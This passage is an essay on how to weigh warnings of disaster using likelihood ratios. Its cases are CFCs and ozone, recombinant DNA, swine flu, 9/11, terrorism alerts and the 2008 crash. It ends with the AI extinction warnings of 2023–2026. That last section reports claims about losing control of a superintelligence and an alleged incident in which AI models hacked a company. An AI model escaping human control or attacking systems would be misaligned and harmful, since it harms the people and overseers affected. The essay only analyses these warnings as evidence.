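All three studies leave out warnings that nobody reported. Lawless started from stories that had made the news, so a chemist's worried letter to a manufacturer would not have been included. A reviewer of Mazur in the magazine *Choice* said there was no comparable study of unheeded, unhyped warnings that later proved true. This gap could bias the 58% in either direction. People may forget unreported false alarms sooner than unreported true warnings, which somebody finds after the disaster, but manufacturers may also have hidden some of the true ones.

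A list of past warnings also leaves out technologies that drew no warning. Most of these were presumably harmless, but some were not. Doctors were late to recognise that oestrogen replacement therapy is associated with more breast cancer, and cities had long chlorinated their water to prevent stomach infections before anyone discovered that this produces carcinogens. Such cases count against the people who should have warned about them.

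Some warnings look false because people acted on them. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so the worst of the predicted damage never came. Programmers likewise spent years repairing software before 1 January 2000, when the Y2K bug was supposed to make computers fail. Bayesian Investor lists Y2K among failed warnings, but the day would have been uneventful whether the danger had been exaggerated or the repairs had worked. To tell which, a researcher would have to look at similar computers that nobody had repaired.

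Occasionally the hazard occurs after people have prepared for it, which shows whether the warning was right. Before the 2011 tsunami in Japan, several people warned that the usual precautions were too weak because planners had overlooked evidence of a huge wave in the year 869. The managers of one nuclear site heeded the warning and protected it adequately, and it survived. If no tsunami had come, people might now cite those precautions as a waste of money.

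The largest catastrophes leave no one to record them. If 100 planets each received one warning of extinction, and 10 of the warnings were true but nobody acted on them, the survivors on the other 90 planets would each look back on one warning and one false alarm. Survivors would see the same record if 50 of the warnings had been true. A perfect record of false alarms about extinction is therefore no evidence that such warnings are usually false, although the passing of a predicted date does refute that prediction.

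### Why the share that came true is not the likelihood ratio

Even a complete list of warnings, with every outcome known, would not give the likelihood ratio of a warning. That ratio compares how often hazardous technologies draw warnings with how often harmless ones do, so it depends on all the technologies that drew none. The table shows two invented fields with 1,000 technologies each, and with the same 31 warnings as in Mazur's study:

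| | Field with few hazards | Field with many hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous technologies | 50 | 500 |
| Hazardous technologies that drew a warning | 18 (36%) | 18 (3.6%) |
| Harmless technologies | 950 | 500 |
| Harmless technologies that drew a warning | 13 (1.4%) | 13 (2.6%) |
| Share of warnings that were true | 58% | 58% |
| Likelihood ratio of a warning | 26 | 1.4 |

People who warn in the first field are very good at finding the few real hazards, while those in the second do hardly better than someone who picks technologies at random. Yet anyone who looked only at the warnings would see 18 true and 13 false in both fields. If a listener starts with a 2% probability of a hazard, a warning in the first field, with a ratio of 26, would raise it to about 35%. A warning in the second, with a ratio of 1.4, would raise it to less than 3%.

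The 58% is a posterior probability, because it already combines how common hazards were with how well people detected them. Someone who hears a new warning very much like Mazur's cases can use it directly as a starting estimate. But it doesn't apply in a field where hazards are much rarer or much more common.

The ratio for a scientific source is different because it compares true warnings with false ones, and both are in the record. Studies like Mazur's can therefore help a listener choose between warnings, but they can't show how much evidence a warning provides in the first place.

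Weather services can measure how accurate their tornado warnings are because they record the tornadoes that followed a warning, the tornadoes that struck without one, the warnings that no tornado followed, and the days with neither. To do the same for technologies, someone would have to start from a list of products instead of a list of warnings. A food regulator's register of the additives in use in 1960 might work, since it would include the ones that nobody ever complained about.

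## Comparing specific and general warnings whose outcome is known

Nobody has tested warnings against such a register, so the evidence on what details add to a warning comes mostly from single cases. Each case raises the same questions: what did the speakers name, what could a listener have known then, what happened, and what should the listener have inferred without knowing the outcome? The last is the hardest to answer fairly, because a listener can reason well and still end up with a false belief.

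| Warning | What it named | What it left open | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain gases will destroy ozone (1974) | The gases, the reactions and the altitude; later a loss of 10% or more | Reactions on particles | The hazard was real, but the worst loss came through other reactions |
| Recombinant DNA could be hazardous (1974) | Experiments to postpone | Which disease, how many victims, how likely | No known outbreak |
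| Swine flu could return (1976) | The virus, the country and the season | How likely | No epidemic |
| The FBI's Phoenix memo (July 2001) | Suspects at flight schools | Target and date | Al-Qaeda attacked with pilots who had trained at American flight schools |
| The president's daily brief (August 2001) | Al-Qaeda, the United States, possible hijackings | Target, date and method | The same attack |
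| Colour-coded terrorism alerts (2002–2011) | A level of danger | Usually everything else | No attack that an alert had foretold |
| A paper on bankers' incentives (2005) | The incentives, and a freeze in lending between banks | Date and size | A crisis began two years later |
| Perennial forecasts of a crash | Often a cause | A date by which the forecaster would admit error | A crash now and then |

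### CFCs and the ozone layer

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a three-page article about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in spray cans and refrigerators. These gases don't dissolve in rain or react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so Molina and Rowland calculated that they would last for 40 to 150 years. They would eventually drift up to the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. There the light would break them apart and release chlorine atoms (Cl), which destroy ozone (O3) in two steps:

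Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The article gave no figure for the total ozone loss. Rowland (2006) recalls in *Stratospheric ozone depletion* that the two men calculated a loss of 10% or more for the next century if emissions stayed at the 1972 level, and that they called for a worldwide ban.

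Molina had worked on lasers and Rowland on radioactivity, and neither had significant experience of atmospheric chemistry, so a listener who went by credentials might have ignored them. But other people could check their claims. Some critics doubted that molecules nearly five times as heavy as air could reach the ozone layer. Molina and Rowland had predicted that the amount of one CFC would stay about level through the lower atmosphere, fall steeply above it, and be close to zero above about 35 km. In 1975 two research groups collected air with balloons, and their measurements matched the prediction very well.

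Suppose a listener had given the theory a 30% chance of being right, and thought such a match 90% likely if it was right and 20% likely if it was wrong. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, so the match would raise the listener's estimate from 30% to about 66%. But the balloon measurements tested only the first half of the argument, not how much ozone the chlorine destroyed.

Estimates of the eventual ozone loss kept changing. A panel of the US National Research Council put it at 7.5% in 1976 and later at 16.5% (Jacobs, 1980, *New assessments of ozone depletion*), while a British government report considered such estimates of doubtful significance. The American estimate then fell to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and between 2% and 4% in 1984, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. Meanwhile, nobody could find a loss. A paper published by the United Nations Environment Programme reports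 that three groups, one of them at the CFC manufacturer Du Pont, analysed measurements from 1970 to 1979 and all found a slight increase in ozone, too small to distinguish from no change.

At the start of 1984, a careful listener would have believed in the mechanism and expected a small loss of ozone over many decades. In May 1985, Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station had fallen from 300–320 units in the 1960s to below 200.

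This hole formed through chemistry that Molina and Rowland hadn't foreseen. During the polar night the stratosphere becomes cold enough for clouds to form. Chlorine compounds that are harmless to ozone react on the cloud particles and release chlorine in a form that sunlight breaks up in spring. The ClO molecules then react with each other, so the destruction no longer depends on free oxygen atoms, which are scarce there. Most of the loss was at altitudes of about 15 to 21 km, whereas the 1974 article had put the peak release of chlorine at 25 to 35 km. But Molina and Rowland had themselves written that "essentially nothing is known" about how chlorine might react on particles in the stratosphere.

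Other scientists thought that the weather or natural nitrogen chemistry might explain the hole. In 1987 researchers flew a plane into it. On 23 August, a few days after the sun returned, they found a lot of ClO, but the ozone was still intact. By 16 September about two thirds of the ozone at that altitude had gone, and it was lowest exactly where ClO was highest. This pattern is hard to explain if chlorine wasn't responsible.

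It makes more sense to score the claims in the 1974 warning separately than to call it a failure for not getting every detail right. Molina and Rowland were right about how long CFCs last, that they reach the stratosphere and break up there, and that the chlorine destroys ozone. The size, place and timing of the worst loss all came as a surprise. The estimated size of the loss was the least reliable part of the warning, although a number can easily look like the most scientific part.

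Governments could also act on the warning, because it specified what to ban. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978 (*Ozone and CFC's*), seven years before anyone reported the hole. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, followed in 1987. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, and NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributes its size to unusual weather. It would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak. Antarctic ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level around 2066, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. A general warning that modern chemicals could damage the atmosphere would also have been right, but regulators could not have acted on it.

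### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

A month after Molina and Rowland's article, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* about their own field. Researchers had just learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. The signers asked colleagues everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, into bacteria. They were worried because the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, belongs to a species that lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria.

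The letter's signers specified what to stop but described only in general terms what might happen otherwise. They named no disease, gave no probability, and said they were judging a potential risk, not a demonstrated one.

A listener in 1974 had good reason to think the signers were sincere. Several of them did this kind of work and were asking for a delay in a very competitive field. Berg had already put off his experiment with a monkey virus after another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected to it in 1971. But the signers had almost no data, so they might well have written the same letter even if the hazard wasn't real. The letter was useful evidence that the people closest to the work couldn't rule out a disaster, but it should have raised the listener's estimate of the risk only a little.

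In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the pause with rules requiring riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976.

No known outbreak followed. That could mean the precautions worked or that there was little to guard against, and later research favours the second. When volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain, it disappeared from their guts within days. In 1979 Israel, Chan and colleagues described one of the experiments that the letter had asked people to postpone. They put the DNA of a mouse virus into weakened bacteria, then fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and the mice didn't catch the virus. Biologists had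 also discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, so bacteria usually can't make the proteins these genes code for. The authorities relaxed the rules from the late 1970s onwards, and laboratories have since safely done vast numbers of such experiments under much lighter precautions.

There is a simple way to work out how much an uneventful record proves. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of causing an accident, then:

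probability of no accident = (1 − p)^n

The chance of seeing no outbreaks in n trials falls below 5% once p, the risk per trial, is greater than about 3/n. Suppose 30,000 laboratories worked for ten years, or 300,000 laboratory-years, without an outbreak. The risk is then probably below 1 in 100,000 per laboratory-year. At that rate, the same laboratories would still have about three outbreaks in the next ten years. The record also covers only the kinds of experiment that people did.

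A 2001 experiment makes the outcome of the 1974 warning less clear than it looks. A team in Australia, hoping to make mice infertile, added a gene from the mouse immune system to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice. The signers of the 1974 letter had written that some artificial DNA molecules "could prove biologically hazardous", and this one was hazardous to mice. Their sentence is so broad that a supporter could count the letter as a success, a critic could count it as a false alarm, and neither could refute the other. The narrower fear, that ordinary gene-copying in *E. coli* would start an epidemic, has turned out to be unfounded.

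The false alarm also did fairly little harm, delaying research by a year or two. James Watson, who signed the letter, later called the pause a mistake. Berg defended the meeting in *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured* (2008), partly because it won the public's trust. Both can cite the same record, because they disagree about whether finding out if the danger was real justified the delay.

### Swine flu in 1976

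In January 1976 a new strain of influenza made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. It resembled the strain that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. American health officials warned that the new strain could return the following winter as an epidemic. They had specified the virus, the country and the season, so people could check the warning once that winter ended.

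Hansen and Tickner list the officials' reasons. New strains typically appeared in small numbers late in one flu season and came back in force in the next. According to one theory, major epidemics came every eleven years, and according to another, dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy. Every new strain had caused a major epidemic.

These four arguments all rested on the same few epidemics. The eleven-year cycle was based on only two intervals, between the outbreaks of 1946, 1957 and 1968. A listener who treated each argument as independent evidence would have become far too confident.

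However, British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and a study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. Russell Alexander, a member of the government's vaccine committee, proposed making the vaccine but storing it until the virus spread. He wanted to know what evidence would justify moving from storage to vaccination. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials how to use history, later named a question after him. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they advise asking what new facts would change your mind.

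President Ford instead asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million of some 200 million Americans received the vaccine. In December the government stopped the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis. By the middle of the month it had received reports of a total of 107 cases among vaccinated and unvaccinated people, including six deaths. The disease affected about 1 in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than 1 in a million unvaccinated people.

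In 1979, Schonberger and colleagues made a fuller count and found 1,098 cases between October 1976 and January 1977, 532 of them in people who had recently had the vaccine. They estimated just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, or nearly 400 among the 40 million people vaccinated against a swine flu epidemic that did not occur.

Because the warning was specific, a listener could have revised it before the winter. Suppose someone thought in March that an epidemic was 20% likely, and that if one was on its way, there was a 70% chance of outbreaks somewhere else by October. None appeared. The probability should then have fallen to about 7%:

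0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.06 / 0.86 = 0.07

A warning that a dangerous flu could appear some day would have given the listener nothing to look for. It would also have come true soon, since a different strain, the "Russian flu", spread around the world starting in 1977.

The false warning may still have been worth acting on. Hansen and Tickner's figures for the vaccinations, lawsuits and compensation total roughly $225 million. The 1968 pandemic had cost the American economy $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss of that size, the programme would have paid for itself at any probability of a pandemic above about 6%, leaving aside deaths from the flu and the vaccine. If it could have prevented only half the loss, the threshold would be about 12%. But storing the vaccine might have been better than either vaccinating everyone or doing nothing, and the committee hardly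 discussed it.

### The warnings before 11 September 2001

On 10 July 2001, Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, sent a memo to FBI headquarters and to colleagues in New York. He had noticed that a surprising number of the people he was investigating were studying at civil aviation schools, and he suspected that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was sending students to them. He recommended that the FBI list all such schools in the country, contact them, discuss his theory with other agencies, and seek access to foreign students' visa records.

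President Bush's intelligence briefing of 6 August was titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It ran to about a page and a half and was mostly history. It mentioned suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks", but no date, target or plan. According to the 9/11 Commission, this was the 36th item about bin Laden or al-Qaeda in the president's briefings that year, and the first on a possible attack inside the United States.

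On 11 September, al-Qaeda hijackers who had trained at American flight schools flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, and nearly 3,000 people died.

Both warnings were right about the enemy and the country, but only Williams gave his readers something they could act on right away. However, he told the commission that he had been thinking of a bomb on board, not suicide pilots, and the men he named didn't take part in the attack. As with CFCs, a specific warning could point in the right direction even though its author had the wrong mechanism in mind.

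The memo failed because hardly anyone used it. The managers at headquarters he had addressed it to didn't see it until after the attack. The commission doubted that acting on the memo would have exposed the plot, but thought it might have made the FBI take the case of Zacarias Moussaoui more seriously. Moussaoui was a flight student whom agents in Minnesota arrested in August.

A reader could have inferred little from the president's brief beyond what the previous 35 items had suggested. But the brief mentioned about 70 FBI investigations related to bin Laden, and someone could have asked what the agents were finding.

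In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), the political scientist Erik Dahl compares attacks that succeeded with attacks that intelligence helped to stop. He finds that broad warnings were common before successful attacks and seldom helped. Intelligence led to prevention when it was precise about a particular operation and decision makers were receptive to it. The usual explanation of intelligence failures comes from Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which argues that analysts had the right signals but couldn't pick them out from the misleading ones.

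One of his successes is the Battle of Midway in 1942. American codebreakers had learned that Japan would attack a place it called "AF", which they believed was the island of Midway. To check, they had the base there report by radio, without code, that its equipment for making fresh water had broken down. Soon a Japanese message mentioned that AF was short of water. The American navy was waiting when the Japanese fleet arrived. No one could have run such a test on a warning that Japan might attack somewhere in the Pacific.

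Dahl's finding probably exaggerates the difference between precise and general warnings. If a general warning makes guards more alert and a plotter gives up, nobody records a success, whereas an informer's tip about a bomb leads to arrests and a trial. Precise information also tends to appear late, after the plotters have settled the details, and for some plots that may be too late. Still, the outcome of Williams's memo is consistent with Dahl's two conditions, since the memo was fairly precise but never reached anyone receptive.

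### Why the colour-coded alerts failed

In March 2002 the US government introduced a scale of five colours, from green through blue, yellow and orange to red, to tell the public how great the danger from terrorism was. The national level never fell below yellow in nine years, so people could learn nothing from a yellow level. A rise to orange could be informative because the government raised the level only a few times, but the government usually didn't say where to expect an attack or what kind.

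Jacob Shapiro and Dara Kay Cohen explain in *Color Bind* (2007) why hardly anyone responded to the alerts. The federal government couldn't order states, cities and companies to take precautions, so it had to rely on the alerts to persuade them to act at their own expense. In March 2003 American mayors estimated that the orange level was costing cities about $70 million a week. The government kept most of the intelligence behind each alert secret, so local officials had to take the alerts on trust. After several alerts that nothing seemed to follow, they had little reason to trust the next one.

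A local official who fully believed an orange alert might still have been right to ignore it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack somewhere in the country this week, and 500 cities are equally likely targets. Each city's risk is 1 in 5,000. If extra guards cost a city $100,000 and would prevent $50 million of damage in an attack, they are worth hiring only if the city's risk is above 1 in 500. Now suppose the alert names three cities and the overall danger is unchanged. Each of the three has a risk of 1 in 30 and should hire the guards, while the others can save their money.

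The government once came close to doing this. On 1 August 2004 it raised the threat level to orange only for the financial sector in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington, and named buildings that al-Qaeda had watched, including the New York Stock Exchange. Within days the public learned that most of the surveillance was several years old. That information made the alert less frightening, but it also let people judge how seriously to take it, which they couldn't do with a colour alone.

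In 2011 the government replaced the colours with alerts that expire on a set date and are supposed to describe the threat and suggest precautions.

### Who predicted the crash of 2008?

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented the paper *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* to a conference of central bankers. Most of the audience assumed that it had made the world safer. Rajan argued that investment managers earned large bonuses in good years and lost little in bad ones, so they had an incentive to take risks that usually paid a little extra but very occasionally caused huge losses. They also had reasons to copy each other, because a manager was unlikely to be fired for losing money when everyone else did. Banks kept some of these risks, so they might stop lending to each other if people began to doubt that the banks were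 sound.

Lending between banks seized up in August 2007, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008.

Rajan gave a mechanism and an observable consequence, but no date. He described the probability of a "catastrophic meltdown" as greater than before but still small. A listener could have checked parts of the argument in 2005 by looking at how banks paid their staff and which risks they had kept. His warning also deserved more weight because it contradicted the mood of an influential audience. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, replied that the premise was largely misguided. A regulator could have used the paper to change the rules on pay or make banks hold more capital, but it was of little use to an investor who wanted to know when to sell.

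At the other extreme, some commentators predict a crash every year. Someone who did this for twenty years, in which there were two crashes, would have predicted both and been wrong 18 times. Each warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the commentator would have given it whether or not a crash was coming.

The economist Paul Samuelson joked in 1966 that the stock market had predicted nine of the last five recessions. A signal that gives false alarms is still useful if it is absent often enough when nothing is wrong. Suppose the five recessions came in five of 20 years, and the four false alarms came in four of the other 15. The market then fell before every recession and in 27% of the other years, so a fall was about 3.75 times as likely before a recession as at other times.

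After 2008 many people claimed to have seen the crisis coming. Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, set conditions for taking such a claim seriously in *"No One Saw This Coming"* (2009):

- The forecaster explained how they had reached the conclusion.
- They predicted a recession as well as a fall in property prices, and explained how one would lead to the other.
- They had published the prediction themselves before the event.
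- They said roughly when it would happen.

These rules exclude commentators who only said that the boom couldn't last. They would also exclude Rajan's paper, which gave no timing. Bezemer found twelve people who qualified, including Robert Shiller, Nouriel Roubini and Dean Baker. Timing was difficult even for them. Baker described a housing bubble in 2002, about four years before prices peaked.

The conditions make it possible to say whether a prediction came true, but they don't rule out luck. Suppose 5,000 people publish economic forecasts, and for any given period 1% of them happen to predict a property crash and a recession, with a plausible explanation. Luck alone would then produce 50 correct forecasters, more than four times as many as Bezemer found. Bezemer's best reply is that his twelve reasoned alike, paying close attention to debt and to flows of money that standard models left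 out. If this is why they were right, other people who use the same methods should do better than average at predicting the next crisis. To test this, someone would have to list those people before the crisis happens.

### What chosen cases can't show

These four cases don't show that specific warnings come true more often than general ones. The warnings about CFCs and bankers' incentives were right, the Phoenix memo was mostly right, and only the swine flu warning was wrong. But these cases are famous, and historians remember a specific warning mainly if it was strikingly right or expensively wrong. Someone could as easily pick four specific warnings that failed, such as Harold Camping's date for Judgment Day. Hand-picked cases don't give a success rate, for the same reason that Clarke and Eddy's list of vindicated experts doesn't.

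The people who write the histories may also have a stake in them. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency's collection of ignored warnings, prompted Hansen and Tickner's search for false alarms. The agency acknowledged that its contributors had strong views and that most had taken part in the events. Farman, who had discovered the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on ozone. He knew the subject as well as anyone, but he was not a neutral judge of whether governments should have listened sooner.

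In these cases, details made the warnings easier to check or act on. Listeners could check the CFC warning with balloons and the swine flu warning by waiting a few months, and they could have acted on the Phoenix memo by telephoning flight schools. The swine flu officials were as specific as Molina and Rowland but were still wrong, although their details made the error easy to discover.

### Do general warnings lead researchers to specific hazards?

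Defenders of general warnings can reply that somebody has to be worried before anyone looks for a mechanism. The history of ozone seems to support them. In 1969 a leading researcher described the chemistry of the stratosphere with 17 reactions and thought that no others mattered. None of the 17 involved nitrogen or chlorine. Soon afterwards, people became alarmed about fleets of supersonic airliners, such as Concorde and a planned Boeing aircraft. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding the Boeing project and ordered a three-year study of how such aircraft might affect the stratosphere. According to Rowland, the study greatly increased what scientists knew about the stratosphere. The review *Model Predictions* also describes researchers modelling the effects of aircraft before those of CFCs.

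This example is weaker than it looks. The concern about aircraft was itself fairly specific, since chemists had named nitrogen oxides from the engines as the danger. Rowland also took up CFCs out of curiosity rather than because of that concern. He had learned in 1972 that the British scientist James Lovelock had detected one of them in the air everywhere he looked, and he wanted to know what would eventually happen to it. The US Atomic Energy Commission let him use money from his existing budget to study the question. The research on aircraft did make the answer easier to find.

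Recombinant DNA is a better example. A mostly general warning prompted experiments that might otherwise have gone unfunded, and they showed less danger than people had feared. That result was as valuable as the discovery of a serious hazard would have been.

So the reply is right that a weak warning can justify research. Suppose a listener thinks a hazard has only a 3% chance of being real, and a study would have an even chance of finding it in time to prevent $10 billion of harm. The study is then worth up to $150 million (0.03 × 0.5 × $10 billion). This is a reason to investigate, but the 3% should change only when the results come in. The warning also has to tell researchers roughly where to look. Berg and his colleagues named two kinds of experiment, and other scientists could test one of them on mice. If Berg's group had written only that biology could be dangerous, nobody would have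 known which experiment to do.

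## A worked example with the AI extinction warnings of 2023 to 2026

Nobody knows yet how the warnings about extinction from AI will turn out, so a listener has to judge them without hindsight. The best known are a one-sentence statement from May 2023, an open letter that employees of AI companies published in July 2026, and a researcher's resignation that September.

### What the speakers committed themselves to

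The Center for AI Safety published the 2023 statement, which is one sentence long. It says "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei), and the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Philosophers, lawyers and climate scientists also signed, but no leaders of Meta did. According to the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers wanted to make it more acceptable to debate the most severe risks from AI.

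The letter of 28 July 2026 was titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on his blog, thezvi. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of progress accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control" the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the whole field, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

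In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after about three years of AI research there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Coxon accused both companies of racing to build a self-improving superintelligence. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

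| Warning | What the speakers named | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 statement | Extinction, and two risks of similar importance | How, when and how probably it would happen; what to do about it |
| July 2026 letter | AI speeding up its own development; a request to one government | Any particular harm, including extinction; dates; probabilities |
| Coxon's post | Extinction, by the end of the decade; two companies | How probable it is |
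| Hubinger's reply | Extinction, a probability and a period; a missing plan | How he arrived at the probability |

### What the wording rules out

The 2023 sentence is about priorities, so people who disagree widely about the probability of extinction could all sign it honestly.

The July letter is more specific about the mechanism but vaguer about the harm. Mowshowitz thinks its organisers were right to be ambiguous, because this let people sign without accepting a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares, who wanted the letter to mention an option to stop, complains that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or machines that replace humanity. The signers' comments differ just as widely. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to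 survive, so not all of the 1,224 signatures can be counted as warnings of extinction.

Coxon's most informative claim is about his colleagues' beliefs. He had worked with them, so he could know what they thought, and Hubinger and another Anthropic research leader, Samuel Marks, confirmed his claim. Marks added that senior employees are more worried than junior ones. An anonymous staff survey could check that. But a listener who accepts all this still has to ask whether the fear among the people building AI is justified.

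Hubinger gave a number and a period, but ten years of human survival would barely count against his estimate. Someone who accepts it gives survival to September 2036 a probability of at most 90%, and someone who puts the risk at 0.1% gives it a probability of 99.9%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.9.

His figure is also hard to combine with other people's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes Amodei as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which may include outcomes that most people would survive.

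### Whether the speakers can know

Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves say this. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) replies that neither Coxon nor Hubinger showed any inside knowledge. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to an incident in July in which OpenAI's models hacked another company. Ball says he could have made up that story himself, and that Hubinger's 10% seems to have no basis.

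Hinton has put the risk at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, also calls any figure a wild guess, but he thinks a catastrophe from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Ball's criticism is fair for the probability but not for everything Hubinger said. Hubinger's job is to find ways of aligning AI, so he is about as well placed as anyone to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His statement that it has none deserves a lot of weight, especially since it is awkward for an employee to admit. But his 10% chance of extinction also depends on whether anyone will build a superintelligence within ten years, what governments will do, and whether a misaligned superintelligence would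 kill everybody, and he has no special record of judging any of these.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote that if companies build a superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. The condition makes his warning easier to assess, because a reader can accept his judgment about alignment while disagreeing with him about how soon a superintelligence will arrive.

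### The charge that extinction is good marketing

When Hubinger wrote his reply, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Many people took the reply for either a blunder or a deliberate attempt to make the product sound powerful. That month, the writer Mark O'Connell argued in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) that apocalyptic ideas feed AI hype and serve the industry's need for investment.

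Coxon answered that he had given up his own stake. He told Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and that he had left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Someone who only wanted attention could easily have waited another two months, so this is a fairly good costly signal. It has limits, though, because he still owns shares in OpenAI and said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later.

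The sacrifice is evidence that Coxon is sincere, which Ball already accepts. In October, Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that technology companies have spent years promoting the idea that a few geniuses build machines beyond ordinary people's understanding, and have ended up believing it themselves. On this account, the builders would sincerely fear their creation whether or not it was dangerous. That makes a warning more likely when there is no hazard, even if nobody is lying, and no sacrifice can rule it out.

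Some evidence counts against Ball's account. As he notes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the industry can hardly have invented the story. But the industry may have spread it, and people who already believed the story may have been more likely to join the industry.

Ball also worries that talk of extinction distracts politicians from fraud, deepfakes and other harms AI is doing now. It may well do so, but that has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

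Other insiders have replied to the marketing charge. Coxon said that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit their fear in private, as TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reported. If so, their public statements understate what they believe, but outsiders can't check private conversations. Later in September, current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers said in videos that their concern was sincere, though insincere people would say the same. They also said that companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. This is more useful evidence because, if true, it means that warning is bad for a career.

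According to the same story, Anthropic planned to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is the weakest evidence, because a company has a legal reason to list such risks whether or not it takes them seriously.

People who dismiss the warnings also have motives. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, attributed the reaction to Coxon's post to "fear of data centers, fear of change". The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) reports that his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models, and had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere. Michael gave no reason to think that a superintelligence would be safe. He would probably have dismissed the warning whether or not it was true, so his dismissal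 is almost no evidence against it.

### How many judgments there were

The three warnings have many people in common. Amodei signed both the 2023 statement and the July letter. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks were colleagues. Christiano supported Coxon's warning, but he had written an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016 (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). These people have read the same books and argued with each other for years.

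The July letter drew signatures from rival companies, which makes it less likely that one employer's culture or interests explain them all. But about half came from Anthropic. Shortly after publication, Andrew Trask compared the number of signers with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
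| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

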